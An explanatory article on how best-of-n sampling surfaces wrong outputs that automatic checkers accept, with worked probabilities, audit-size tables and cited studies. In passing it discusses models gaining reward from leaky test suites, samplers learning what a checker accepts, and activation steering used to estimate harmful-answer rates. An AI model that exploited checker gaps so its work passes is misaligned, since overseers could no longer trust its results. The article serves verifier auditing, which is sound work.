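# How Best-of-n Selection Finds a Checker's False Accepts: Sample Counts, KL Divergence and Concentration

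## What is a checker's false accept, and what does best-of-n selection do?

A language model that answers the same prompt many times gives different answers, some right and some wrong. In best-of-n selection, a program draws n answers, scores each with an automatic checker and returns the one with the highest score. This takes more computing time but no further training. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes best-of-n with a checker as the standard baseline among parallel sampling methods.

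The selection then depends on the checker. Nearly every checker accepts some wrong answers, and a program that searches many answers for one the checker accepts will eventually find one of these. A flaw that hardly matters when the model answers once can therefore matter a good deal when it answers a thousand times. We can largely work out how much it matters with arithmetic, which needs only a few terms.

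The base model generates the samples that best-of-n selection chooses from; many papers call it the reference policy. A checker, which most papers call a "verifier", is any procedure that passes, fails or scores an output. Examples include unit tests (which run code on fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones), proof checkers, classifiers, reward models trained to predict human ratings, and language models acting as judges.

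A pass/fail checker gives only two verdicts, so all the outputs it accepts tie. A graded checker gives each output a score, which ranks the accepted outputs. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study of imperfect checkers, turns a score between 0 and 1 into a pass/fail checker by picking a threshold and accepting every output that reaches it. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong outputs through but usually also rejects some right ones.

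A false accept is a wrong output that the checker passes or ranks as good. Papers also call it a false positive.

### How a wrong output gets through

One task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises with unit tests, is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reproduce an answer from the model CodeGen-6B whose body is a single line: `return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]`. The filter is correct, but `int` drops the decimal part of each number. Given the list 0.5, −4 and 3.7, the function returns 0, which is not positive, and 3. The original tests for this task contain only integers, which `int` leaves unchanged, so the code passes all of them. It fails on the decimals in HumanEval+, an extended test suite.

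The test author left some inputs untested, and the model happened to write code that fails on exactly those inputs, with nothing adversarial involved. Stroebl and colleagues read ten false accepts by hand and found similar failures: functions that mishandle an empty list and loops that time out on large inputs.

Tests that a model writes for itself have gaps too. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran generated test suites against 82,579 candidate patches from coding agents across 619 software tasks. The best configuration produced a suite that failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix in 59.29% of tasks. The suite also accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones in only 9.21% of tasks. That drop includes both false accepts and rejections of correct patches, so it is weak evidence of how common false accepts are. But it shows that a test suite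 can look sound against one known fix and still misjudge other patches.

Proof checkers are the hardest case for the claim that nearly every checker errs. Stroebl and colleagues class them as oracles, free of false positives, because a proof that the software verifies is correct. That holds for the exact formal statement and the axioms in use, but users often care about something slightly different, so "wrong" has to mean wrong for the task the user had in mind. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that its agents sometimes produced a proof that compiled in the proof assistant Lean but established only a weaker version of the intended theorem. Other agents or humans had to catch this in review. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) points out that a proof can also compile while relying on an axiom that the task forbids. To prevent this, it uses a tool that runs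 Lean's own check, compares the submission with a trusted copy of the statement, and restricts the axioms.

Experiments also need a way to decide which accepted outputs are wrong, usually a stronger checker. Stroebl and colleagues treat a program as correct if it passes the extended tests, and note that the true number of false accepts would be higher if those tests also miss bugs. The extended tests can also reject correct programs. On 28 tasks from a related benchmark, MBPP+, every solution that passed the basic tests failed the extended ones, mainly because a comparison function broke on very large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues dropped those tasks so that correct programs would not be counted as false accepts.

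### Three quantities that often share a name

Suppose that, for a certain prompt, a single draw from the base model has a 20% chance of being correct and accepted by the checker, and a 0.1% chance of being wrong but accepted anyway. The checker rejects the answer the remaining 79.9% of the time.

The acceptance rate, a, is the chance that the checker accepts one draw, rightly or wrongly. Here, a = 0.20 + 0.001 = 0.201. Three numbers describe the false accepts.

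| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-accept probability, p | chance that one draw is both wrong and accepted | 0.001 |
| False positive rate | chance that the checker accepts an output, given that it is wrong | at least 0.00125 |
| False share, p/a | chance that an output is wrong, given that the checker accepts it | about 0.005 |

The middle row has no single value because the example doesn't specify how many of the rejected answers were right. If all of them were wrong, 80% of draws are wrong and the rate is 0.001/0.8, or 0.125%. If half of them were right, only about 40% of draws are wrong and the rate doubles to 0.25%, while p and the false share stay the same.

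The false-accept probability p determines how many draws it takes for a false accept to appear, on the order of 1/p. The false share is the chance that an accepted answer, picked without regard to score, is wrong. The false positive rate comes closest to describing the checker by itself, but it still depends on the base model because it averages over the wrong answers that model tends to give. For example, a model that never writes a stray `int` will never trigger the integers-only flaw.

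These three quantities can differ widely. In a simplified model of coding tasks, with values that Stroebl and colleagues took from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the checker accepts every correct program and rejects 75% of incorrect ones, so its false positive rate is 25% on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, where 87% of draws are correct, p is 0.13 × 0.25, or about 3%, and the false share is under 4%. On hard tasks, where only 13% of draws are correct, p is about 22% and the false share is 63%.

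This matters for reading the literature because papers use the terms differently. Dorner and colleagues use "false positive rate" in the standard sense and "precision" for one minus the false share. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for something close to the false share, the fraction of passing solutions that are wrong, and plot it against the number of attempts. A reader who took their rising curves for the standard rate would wrongly conclude that the tests got worse as sampling continued. The standard rate appears in their appendix as one minus what they call "soundness".

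*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) contains a smaller example. To see how far unit tests could be trusted, the researchers took 216 bug fixes that had passed the tests but differed from the reference fix, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which runs a fuller hidden suite. LeetCode rejected four. The paper reports this as a "false-positive rate" of 1.85%, but it is a false share, because the denominator is 216 accepted fixes, and it covers only the riskier part of the accepted fixes. It doesn't measure what fraction of wrong fixes the tests let through. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) instead builds artificial checkers that reject roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of incorrect programs. This fixes the false positive rate at about 75%, 50% or 25%, but the false share still depends on the model. Interpreting a reported rate therefore requires knowing whether its denominator is all draws,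 wrong draws or accepted draws.

### Two selection rules

Best-of-n draws n independent samples and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Resampling until acceptance draws samples one at a time and returns the first one that the checker accepts. "Rejection sampling" usually means resampling until acceptance, and Dorner and colleagues use the term this way, but OpenAI gives it as another name for best-of-n in a post on the mathematics of that method.

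Resampling sets no limit on the number of draws. It takes 1/a draws on average, about five in the example, but an unlucky run can take many more. Its output follows the base model's distribution restricted to accepted answers, so for this prompt it returns a wrong answer with probability equal to the false share, about 0.5%, however many draws it took. Dorner and colleagues point out that the user controls the number of draws only indirectly, through the threshold, and that the draws are hard to run in parallel.

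Best-of-n fixes the number of draws in advance and always returns an answer. With a pass/fail checker, it returns a random accepted draw, or a random rejected one if the checker accepted none. In the example, the checker rejects all four draws about 41% of the time and all ten about 11% of the time. A graded checker also ranks the accepted answers, so a false accept that outscores every correct answer is returned whenever it is among the n draws. A larger n makes that more likely, so a false accept that is rare in single draws can become common among returned outputs.

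Real systems often combine the rules. For the "high compute" results of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic sampled several attempts at each software problem in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The model scored 82.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such problems, compared with 77.2% without the extra sampling. Here a false accept has to get past a pass/fail checker and then score highest on a graded one.

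In 2025, OpenAI named a feature of its coding agent Codex after best-of-n. According to the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, the feature lets a user see several attempts at one task and pick the best, so the checker is a person. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026) says the option was still available in April 2026, with up to four attempts. The mathematics agent Aletheia, from Google DeepMind (2026), is closer to resampling, because its generator starts over when its verifier finds a critical flaw in a solution. When the flaws are minor, however, a reviser fixes the existing draft, so the next candidate is not an independent draw.

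Developers also train models on selected attempts. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a weather-reporting agent, fine-tuned models only on attempts that had earned full credit from a checker and met several further conditions, keeping at most two per question. About 32% of a smaller model's attempts and 55% of a larger model's earned full credit while using the required tool. A false accept that passes this selection becomes a training example for the next model, so it can affect more than one user.

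### KL divergence

Selection changes which outputs come back, and KL divergence measures by how much. Write P(x) for the probability that the base model produces output x, and Q(x) for the probability that the selection rule returns it. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, over returned outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

The KL divergence is zero when selection changes nothing and grows as selection shifts towards outputs that the base model seldom produces. It is measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. If selection makes every output it returns twice as likely as before, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If it makes them ten times as likely, the divergence is 2.3 nats. OpenAI treats the divergence as a measure of how much optimization a selection rule has applied.

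The simplest case is a rule that keeps only outputs from some set. Let s be the probability that one draw lands in the set. Outputs outside it drop to probability zero, and those inside become 1/s times as likely as before, because their probabilities must again add up to one. The ratio of new to old probability is 1/s for everything the rule returns, so the KL divergence from the original distribution, which is the average logarithm of that ratio, is log(1/s) nats.

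Resampling until acceptance is a rule of this kind, with the accepted outputs as the set. In the example, s is 0.201, so the KL divergence is log(1/0.201), or about 1.60 nats. Any other set with probability 0.201 would give the same KL divergence, even one containing only wrong answers, because the formula depends on s and not on correctness. A rule that returned only the false accepts would have s = 0.001 and a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.91 nats.

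## How many samples does it take before a false accept appears?

If a single draw from the base model has probability p of being a false accept, it has probability 1 − p of being something else. Suppose that p stays the same from draw to draw and that the draws are independent. Then all n draws miss with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one false accept is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Research on repeated sampling uses the same formula to calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The derivation is the same whether the event is a correct answer or a false accept, so anything that follows from the formula alone holds for both.

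For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the approximation 1 − e^(−np), a slight underestimate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives a lower limit of 1 − e^(−np) and an upper limit of np for the exact chance. The upper limit is a good estimate while n is far below 1/p. At p = 0.001, the value in the earlier example, ten draws have a 0.996% chance of containing a false accept, and the upper limit is 1%. The risk is small for one user, but if a million users each ran best-of-ten on a prompt with that p, about 10,000 of the runs would contain a false accept.

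### The waiting time at a fixed p

The number of draws up to and including the first false accept follows a geometric distribution. Its mean is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the chance that the first k draws all miss. Adding up (1 − p)^k gives 1/p. The median is lower, about 0.69/p, because a few very long waits pull the mean up. For any target chance c, setting 1 − (1 − p)^n equal to c and solving for n gives

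n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) ≈ log(1/(1 − c)) / p

A 95% chance therefore takes about 3.0/p draws and a 99% chance about 4.6/p. The table gives exact values, rounded up to whole draws.

| p | Draws for a 50% chance | Mean wait, 1/p | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 69 | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 10^-3 | 693 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10^-4 | 6,932 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
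| 10^-5 | 69,315 | 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10^-6 | 693,147 | 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

If each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a false accept (p = 0.001), a thousand draws will include at least one only about 63% of the time. The figure is about the same in every row of the table when n = 1/p. A thousand draws contain one false accept on average, but about 37% of such batches contain none, 37% contain exactly one and 26% contain two or more. Even after 1,000 misses, the expected wait is still another 1,000 draws. No finite number of draws makes a false accept certain.

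The sampling budget determines which rows matter. At four attempts, the limit in Codex, even p = 0.01 gives only about a 4% chance of a false accept appearing. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and noted that AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, kept improving up to a million. With a million samples, a false accept of probability 10^-6 is more likely than not to be in the pool, though the selection rule may not return it.

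Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, is an integer from 0 to 999, so a checker that compares only final answers accepts a lucky guess. A uniformly random guess has a 0.001 probability of being right. If every sample were such a guess, 1,024 samples would include at least one correct guess 64% of the time, and 13,312 samples would almost always include one.

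Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew samples of both sizes from Qwen3-4B on the 2025 contest. The larger sample contained correct final answers to problems that the smaller one had missed, but GPT-5 classified the reasoning behind those answers as invalid. If a correct solution needs valid reasoning, the extra 12,288 draws per problem added only false accepts to the set of solved problems. GPT-5 is itself an imperfect checker, but the result is what the formula predicts for answers that a model can guess.

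### When p differs from prompt to prompt

The formula applies to a single prompt with its own p. Testers usually report a rate averaged over many prompts, and using that average in the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose that 1% of prompts have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0, so the average is 0.001. Drawing 1,000 samples from one random prompt has a 1% chance of finding a false accept, because the prompt must be one of the vulnerable ones. That is about the same chance as drawing one sample from each of ten random prompts. Drawing one sample from each of 1,000 random prompts raises the chance to 63%. Both ways of drawing 1,000 samples produce one false accept on average, but the single-prompt method produces about 100 of them 1% of the time and none otherwise.

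Variation always works in this direction. The curve (1 − p)^n bends upwards as a function of p, so its average over prompts is at least as high as its value at the average p. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. Writing p̄ for the average of p over prompts,

average of [1 − (1 − p)^n] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^n

The two sides are equal if n = 1 or if every prompt has the same p. At n = 2, their difference is the variance of p.

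The gap can be very large in practice, at least for correct answers. Brown and colleagues tested the small model Gemma-2B on competitive programming problems from the CodeContests benchmark. It solved 0.02% of them on one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts. If each attempt had a 0.02% chance of success on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86%. Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With a uniform probability, it would have reached almost 100%. In both cases, a minority of easier problems accounted for most of the single-attempt average.

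Jensen's inequality also limits what a tester can infer about larger sample sizes. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that if a share q of prompts has no hit after n draws, the share with no hit after k draws, for k larger than n, lies between q^(k/n) and q. If 100 draws per prompt turn up a false accept on 10% of prompts, the share still without one after 1,000 draws could be anywhere from 35% to 90%. It is 35% if all prompts have the same p, and 90% if every prompt without a false accept in the first 100 draws has p = 0. The result depends mostly on how many prompts have p between about 1/1,000 and 1/100, which is too low to show up reliably in 100 draws but high enough to show up in 1,000.

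Sometimes a single prompt determines how many samples are needed. Among 127 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Singh and Singh found one that the model solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved each of the others in more than 20% of attempts. After 100 attempts per problem, the hardest problem is practically the only one likely to remain unsolved. Even after 1,000 attempts, there is a 27% chance that the model has not solved it.

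Variation in p across prompts also lengthens the average wait, because the mean wait is the average of 1/p, which small values of p dominate. If half of the prompts have p = 0.01 and half have p = 0.0001, the average wait is halfway between 100 and 10,000 draws, or 5,050. If every prompt instead had the average p, about 0.005, the average wait would be about 200 draws.

A tester can avoid much of this sampling by moving on to another problem after a failed attempt. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to use a fixed number of attempts on a pool of problems. One keeps sampling a problem until the model solves it. The other makes one attempt at each problem, removes the solved ones and repeats. They proved that the second method is better however success probabilities vary. With a small Llama model on GSM8K, one round of the second method solved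 81% of the problems, while the same number of attempts used on one problem at a time solved 34%.

The same argument applies to a search for prompts with false accepts, if the tester has a stronger checker that can recognise the false accepts. Someone who wants to know whether a checker has flaws anywhere should therefore spread the draws across many prompts. Someone who relies on the checker for one prompt has to sample that prompt.

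### Why the share of prompts without a find can fall as a power of n

Two values of p describe a set of prompts only crudely. The Beta distribution is more flexible. Its density between 0 and 1 is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). α controls how many prompts have a p near zero. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero.

Averaging (1 − p)^n over this distribution gives the share of prompts with no false accept after n draws:

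S(n) = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+n) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+n)] ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · n^(−α) for large n

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. In the simplest case, α = β = 1, all values of p are equally likely and S(n) = 1/(n + 1). The chance of finding no false accept in n samples, averaged over prompts, therefore falls only as a power of n, even though the chance for each prompt falls exponentially.

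This happens because prompts with a high p yield a false accept early, so those that remain after k misses have a lower p on average. If p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution across prompts, it follows Beta(α, β + k) among the remaining ones, a fact Meir and colleagues use in their analysis. The average chance of a false accept on the next draw is then α/(α + β + k), which shrinks roughly as α/k. As a result, the share of prompts with no false accept after n draws falls as the power law n^(−α), rather than exponentially as it would if the chance stayed constant.

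The next table shows the share of prompts that have yielded no false accept, for three sets of prompts with the same average, p̄ = 0.001.

| Draws per prompt | p = 0.001 on every prompt | Beta with α = 0.5, β = 499.5 | p = 0.1 on 1% of prompts, zero on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 57.7% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 21.8% | 99.0% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | 7.0% | 99.0% |

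The uniform and Beta columns are nearly the same at 100 draws but differ by a factor of several thousand at 10,000. With α = 0.5, cutting the share tenfold eventually takes a hundred times as many draws. In the last column the share never drops below 99%, because the base model cannot produce a false accept on that 99% of prompts. A real checker may well show a mixture, with p at exactly zero on some prompts and a wide spread on the others. The prompts where p is zero would then set a floor, and only the part of the share above it would fall as a power of n.

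When α is 1 or less, the average wait over prompts is infinite. Any one prompt has a finite mean wait of 1/p, but enough prompts have a tiny p that the average of 1/p diverges. Meir and colleagues estimated the corresponding exponent for correct answers at 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, well below 1.

Brown and colleagues had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate often falls as a power of the number of attempts, although the formula for a single problem predicts an exponential fall. When success is common, that negative logarithm is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) investigated this apparent conflict in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by re-examining the data for the Pythia family of models on 128 MATH problems. The fall was exponential on each problem, as predicted, while the average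 over problems followed a power law.

They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. A Beta distribution meets this condition with b = α. If all problems have the same p, or if none has a p below some positive minimum, the average falls exponentially instead. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts the proof and adds a case in between: when the density vanishes very quickly near zero, the average falls faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already derived a power law from a Beta distribution, but it models the probability of failure instead of success, so its exponent is β.

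Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents for the Pythia models that range from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest. With exponents this small, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls slowly. Halving it takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and between six and seven times as many for the largest.

There is good reason not to apply these exponents to false accepts. All of these studies measured correct answers, and false-accept probabilities could be distributed quite differently over prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark design contributes to the pattern, since designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty. People who write test suites don't aim for a similar spread of flaws. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that researchers pay more attention to data that show a neat law.

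The data may also not settle the question. Singh and Singh construct two distributions of p that produce identical counts of successes at 64 draws per problem, however many problems there are. In one, p is uniform between 0 and 1, and the failure share falls as 1/(k + 1). In the other, p takes only a limited set of values, and the failure share eventually falls exponentially. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a curve fitted at small sample sizes can pick up a term that later fades, and so give the wrong exponent. A tester can more safely rely on the inequality, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If p varies at all, a large number of draws leaves more prompts without a find than the average p suggests.

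### Near-duplicate samples and low temperature

Language models often produce the same output more than once. In *Ladders in Chaos* (2026), a study of machine translation, about 90% of samples drawn in parallel exactly matched an earlier one, even with a budget of only two. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) took up to 200 samples per prompt from Qwen3-8B and found that the number of distinct outputs levelled off, though more slowly when the model reasoned in a randomly chosen language each time. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 keeps answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Switching models may help less than hoped, because *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended prompts.

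A thousand independent samples count as a thousand draws even if only fifty of the outputs are distinct. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and each of 100 other answers 0.1% of the time, and one of the rare answers is a false accept. Banayeeanzade and colleagues base their measure of diversity on the exponential of the entropy, which acts as an effective number of outputs and is only about 2.2 here. A thousand draws still include the false accept 63% of the time, because p = 0.001 already takes into account the 900 or so draws that repeat the common answer.

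Repetition reduces the effective n when the draws are not independent. A cache that returns a stored answer, or a program that reuses a random seed, produces copies instead of new draws. If n outputs consist of m independent draws and n − m copies, the chance of at least one false accept is 1 − (1 − p)^m. At temperature zero the model always takes its most likely next token, so in principle all n outputs are the same and the effective n is 1. *CarBoN* (2025) compares sampling at a low temperature to buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number.

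Partial copying falls in between. Suppose a system writes ten outlines and completes each one 100 times. The chance of a false accept may differ from outline to outline, just as it does from prompt to prompt. By the same inequality, the 1,000 completions are no more likely to include a false accept than 1,000 independent draws, and they may be equivalent to far fewer.

An exact copy of a rejected output can still produce a false accept if the checker's verdict varies between runs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, have tests that give inconsistent results on the same solution. Two of those problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so some candidate solutions pass on some runs and fail on others. A wrong patch with a 1-in-50 chance of passing each run would have about a 64% chance of passing at least once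 in 50 runs.

Temperature changes p, the chance that a draw is a false accept, as well as producing copies. The model divides its scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, so a token that is r times less likely than the most likely token at T = 1 becomes r^(1/T) times less likely at temperature T. If a false accept depends on one token that is 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token at T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 makes it a million times less likely, and the expected wait grows from about a thousand draws to about a million. If the most likely token leads to the false accept, a lower temperature makes the false accept more common. Lowering the temperature can therefore increase the variation between prompts, pushing p towards zero on some and towards one on others.

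Experiments give some support for an effect of temperature on rare answers. On one AIME problem, Wu and colleagues got 2 correct answers in 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and none at 0.9. This difference alone could be luck, since a constant 2/1,024 chance of success per sample would produce no correct answers in 1,024 samples about 14% of the time. A better comparison uses sample budgets of similar size. Going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples at a single temperature solved no further problems with valid reasoning, while spreading a similar number over temperatures from 0 to 1.2 raised the share solved by 6.67 percentage points, or two problems in a contest of 30.

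Raising the temperature does not necessarily make false accepts more frequent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that much of the probability a higher temperature takes from common outputs goes to invalid ones, and a checker may reject most of those. A value of p measured at one temperature does not reliably predict p at another, so a tester should sample at the temperature the real system uses.

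Some systems avoid repetition by showing the model its earlier attempts. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found that asking for several answers in one pass, or one after another with the previous answers in view, gave more diverse sets than parallel sampling at comparable quality. In *Ladders in Chaos*, samples drawn in sequence hardly repeated at first but repeated more than parallel ones in later rounds. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their forecasts because p no longer stays fixed. The chance of at least one false accept becomes

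1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pₖ is the chance of a false accept on draw k, given that none of the earlier draws was one. If the model also sees the checker's verdicts, pₖ may rise as it learns what the checker accepts, and the wait could be much shorter than 1/p₁.

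## How can the false-accept probability be estimated before one has been seen?

The waiting time for a false accept is about 1/p draws, but a tester who has never seen one doesn't know p. Suppose the tester draws N independent outputs, examines every output the checker accepts, and finds no false accepts. The observed rate is 0/N, but zero is a poor estimate of p because a checker with a small positive p will often give the same result.

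A clean audit has probability (1 − p)^N. The tester can reject, at 95% confidence, any value of p that would make a clean audit less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ log(20)/N ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean draws, p could still be about 0.001. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same bound for software that reads financial documents, and calculates that a bound of 0.001 requires 2,995 clean cases. The earlier table of waiting times has the same figure because it uses the same equation.

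*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of language models. If a model has no failures on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a common test set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%.

A clean result also does little to distinguish between two small values of p. Kaur compares rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. With 520 draws, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it is only very weak evidence for the lower rate. A clean result would need about 4,600 draws to be one-tenth as likely under the higher rate.

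### How large the audit has to be

Suppose a system draws n samples each time someone uses it, and the tester wants at most a probability ε that these samples include a false accept. That probability is at most np, so it is enough to show that p is below ε/n. A clean audit shows this at 95% confidence if 3/N is no larger than ε/n, which means

N ≥ 3n/ε

For n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the audit needs 30,000 draws.

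| Samples per use, n | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 30,000,000 |

At ε = 0.01 the audit is always 300 times as large as the sampling budget it is meant to cover. Good accuracy at small n cannot replace the audit, because it does not determine accuracy at large n.

A checker that only just meets the target will usually fail this audit. If p is exactly 0.0001, 30,000 draws contain no false accepts only 5% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, p has to be about 0.0000017, nearly 60 times lower than the target. A tester who expects to find one false accept can plan for about 4.7n/ε draws, because the 95% upper bound on p is about 4.7/N when exactly one of N draws is a false accept. The tester should fix N and the pass rule in advance, because extending an audit until the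 bound meets the target weakens the 95% guarantee.

The bound depends on which prompts the tester sampled. Thirty thousand draws from one prompt bound p for that prompt, while one draw from each of 30,000 random prompts bounds p̄, the average across prompts. Bounding the average is enough for running best-of-n on another random prompt from the same source. By Jensen's inequality, np̄ is still an upper limit when p varies across prompts.

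The 3/N bound can fail if the tester takes many draws from each of a few prompts. Suppose that 0.3% of prompts have p = 0.3 and the others have p = 0, so p̄ = 0.0009. An audit with 100 draws on each of 300 random prompts would find no false accepts about 41% of the time, because it would include none of the vulnerable prompts. A tester who then treated the 30,000 draws as independent would report an upper bound of 0.0001, one-ninth of the true value.

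### Which outputs need a label

The tester needs to examine only the outputs that the checker accepts, since a rejected output can't be a false accept. In the earlier example, the acceptance rate is 0.201, so an audit of 30,000 draws leaves about 6,000 outputs to examine. At a rate of 0.01, it would leave about 300. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training on checkers' verdicts, also splits the accepted outputs into correct and wrong ones. Its false share, the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong, excludes prompts on which the checker accepts nothing.

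If 6,000 labels are too many, the tester can label a random sample of the accepted outputs. Finding no errors in 600 of them puts an upper bound of about 0.5% on the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Multiplying that by the acceptance rate gives an upper bound on p of about 0.001, the same as labeling every accepted output from about 3,000 draws and finding no errors. Exact duplicates need only one label, but each copy still counts as a draw.

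*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of this kind on tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software problems. The researchers took eight samples per task and kept the distinct patches that passed the tests. Two families of language models labelled these patches without seeing the tests or the reference patch, and a counterexample had to confirm each false accept. Even so, when two people each checked 15 of the confirmed cases, one judged 10 wrong and the other 12.

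Small audits can still show where a checker is weakest. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) scored each task in the coding benchmark MBPP from 16 samples, before training a model on the test results. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of false-accept reward on each task during training. But 16 samples without a false accept on a single task only bound its false-accept probability at 17%.

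### When the ground truth is a stricter checker

If the ground truth is a stricter checker that catches only half of the false accepts, a clean audit of N draws bounds p at 6/N instead of 3/N. If both checkers miss the same kind of error, a clean audit gives no bound for that kind. Ray (2026) gives a similar caution in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* about strict versions of checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls. The strict checkers accepted none of the wrong outputs that Ray generated, but Ray treats them as a working stand-in for correctness and limits that result to those outputs.

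Ray wrote the test outputs to exploit likely bugs. This is a quick way to find a flaw, but it gives no estimate of p, because the base model might never write such an output. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can multiply them along a known false accept to get the probability of that exact output, and p for the prompt must be at least that large.

A stricter checker's wrong rejections do no harm if the audit is clean, but otherwise they can greatly inflate the estimate when p is small. In the earlier example, where 20% of draws are correct and accepted, wrongly failing one in 200 of these would double the estimate of p from 0.1% to 0.2%. In the MBPP experiment, researchers examined every sample that one part of the training had rewarded and the extended tests had flagged as a false accept, and found that only about half were wrong code.

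Stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified had a related problem. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, generated new tests that rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the old ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu, Cao and colleagues had inspected all 500 tasks before this evaluation and, in 53 of them, revised or removed new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) quotes a 2026 audit by Rajan, which found that 28.5% of the benchmark's tasks accept an incorrect patch. Neither figure can replace p in the planning rule, because the 19.78% is a false share according to the stricter tests and the 28.5% is a share of tasks.

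### Importance sampling

Plain sampling becomes expensive when p is small. An estimate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100/p draws, or a million at p = 0.0001. Importance sampling saves draws by sampling from an altered model that produces the event more often, then correcting for the alteration. If P(x) is the base model's probability of output x, and Q(x) is the altered model's probability, then

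p = average over draws from Q of [P(x)/Q(x) × h(x)]

where h(x) is 1 for a false accept and 0 otherwise. Suppose the alteration makes every false accept 1,000 times as likely, raising the total from 0.0001 to 10%. Then 500 draws contain about 50 false accepts, each with a weight of 1/1,000. Their sum is 0.05, and dividing by 500 recovers 0.0001. Plain sampling would find a false accept in only about one of every 20 such batches.

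Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method to estimate how often safety-trained models give harmful answers. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing. To keep the altered model close to the original, they mixed the two models' token probabilities and switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using 10% of the prompts.

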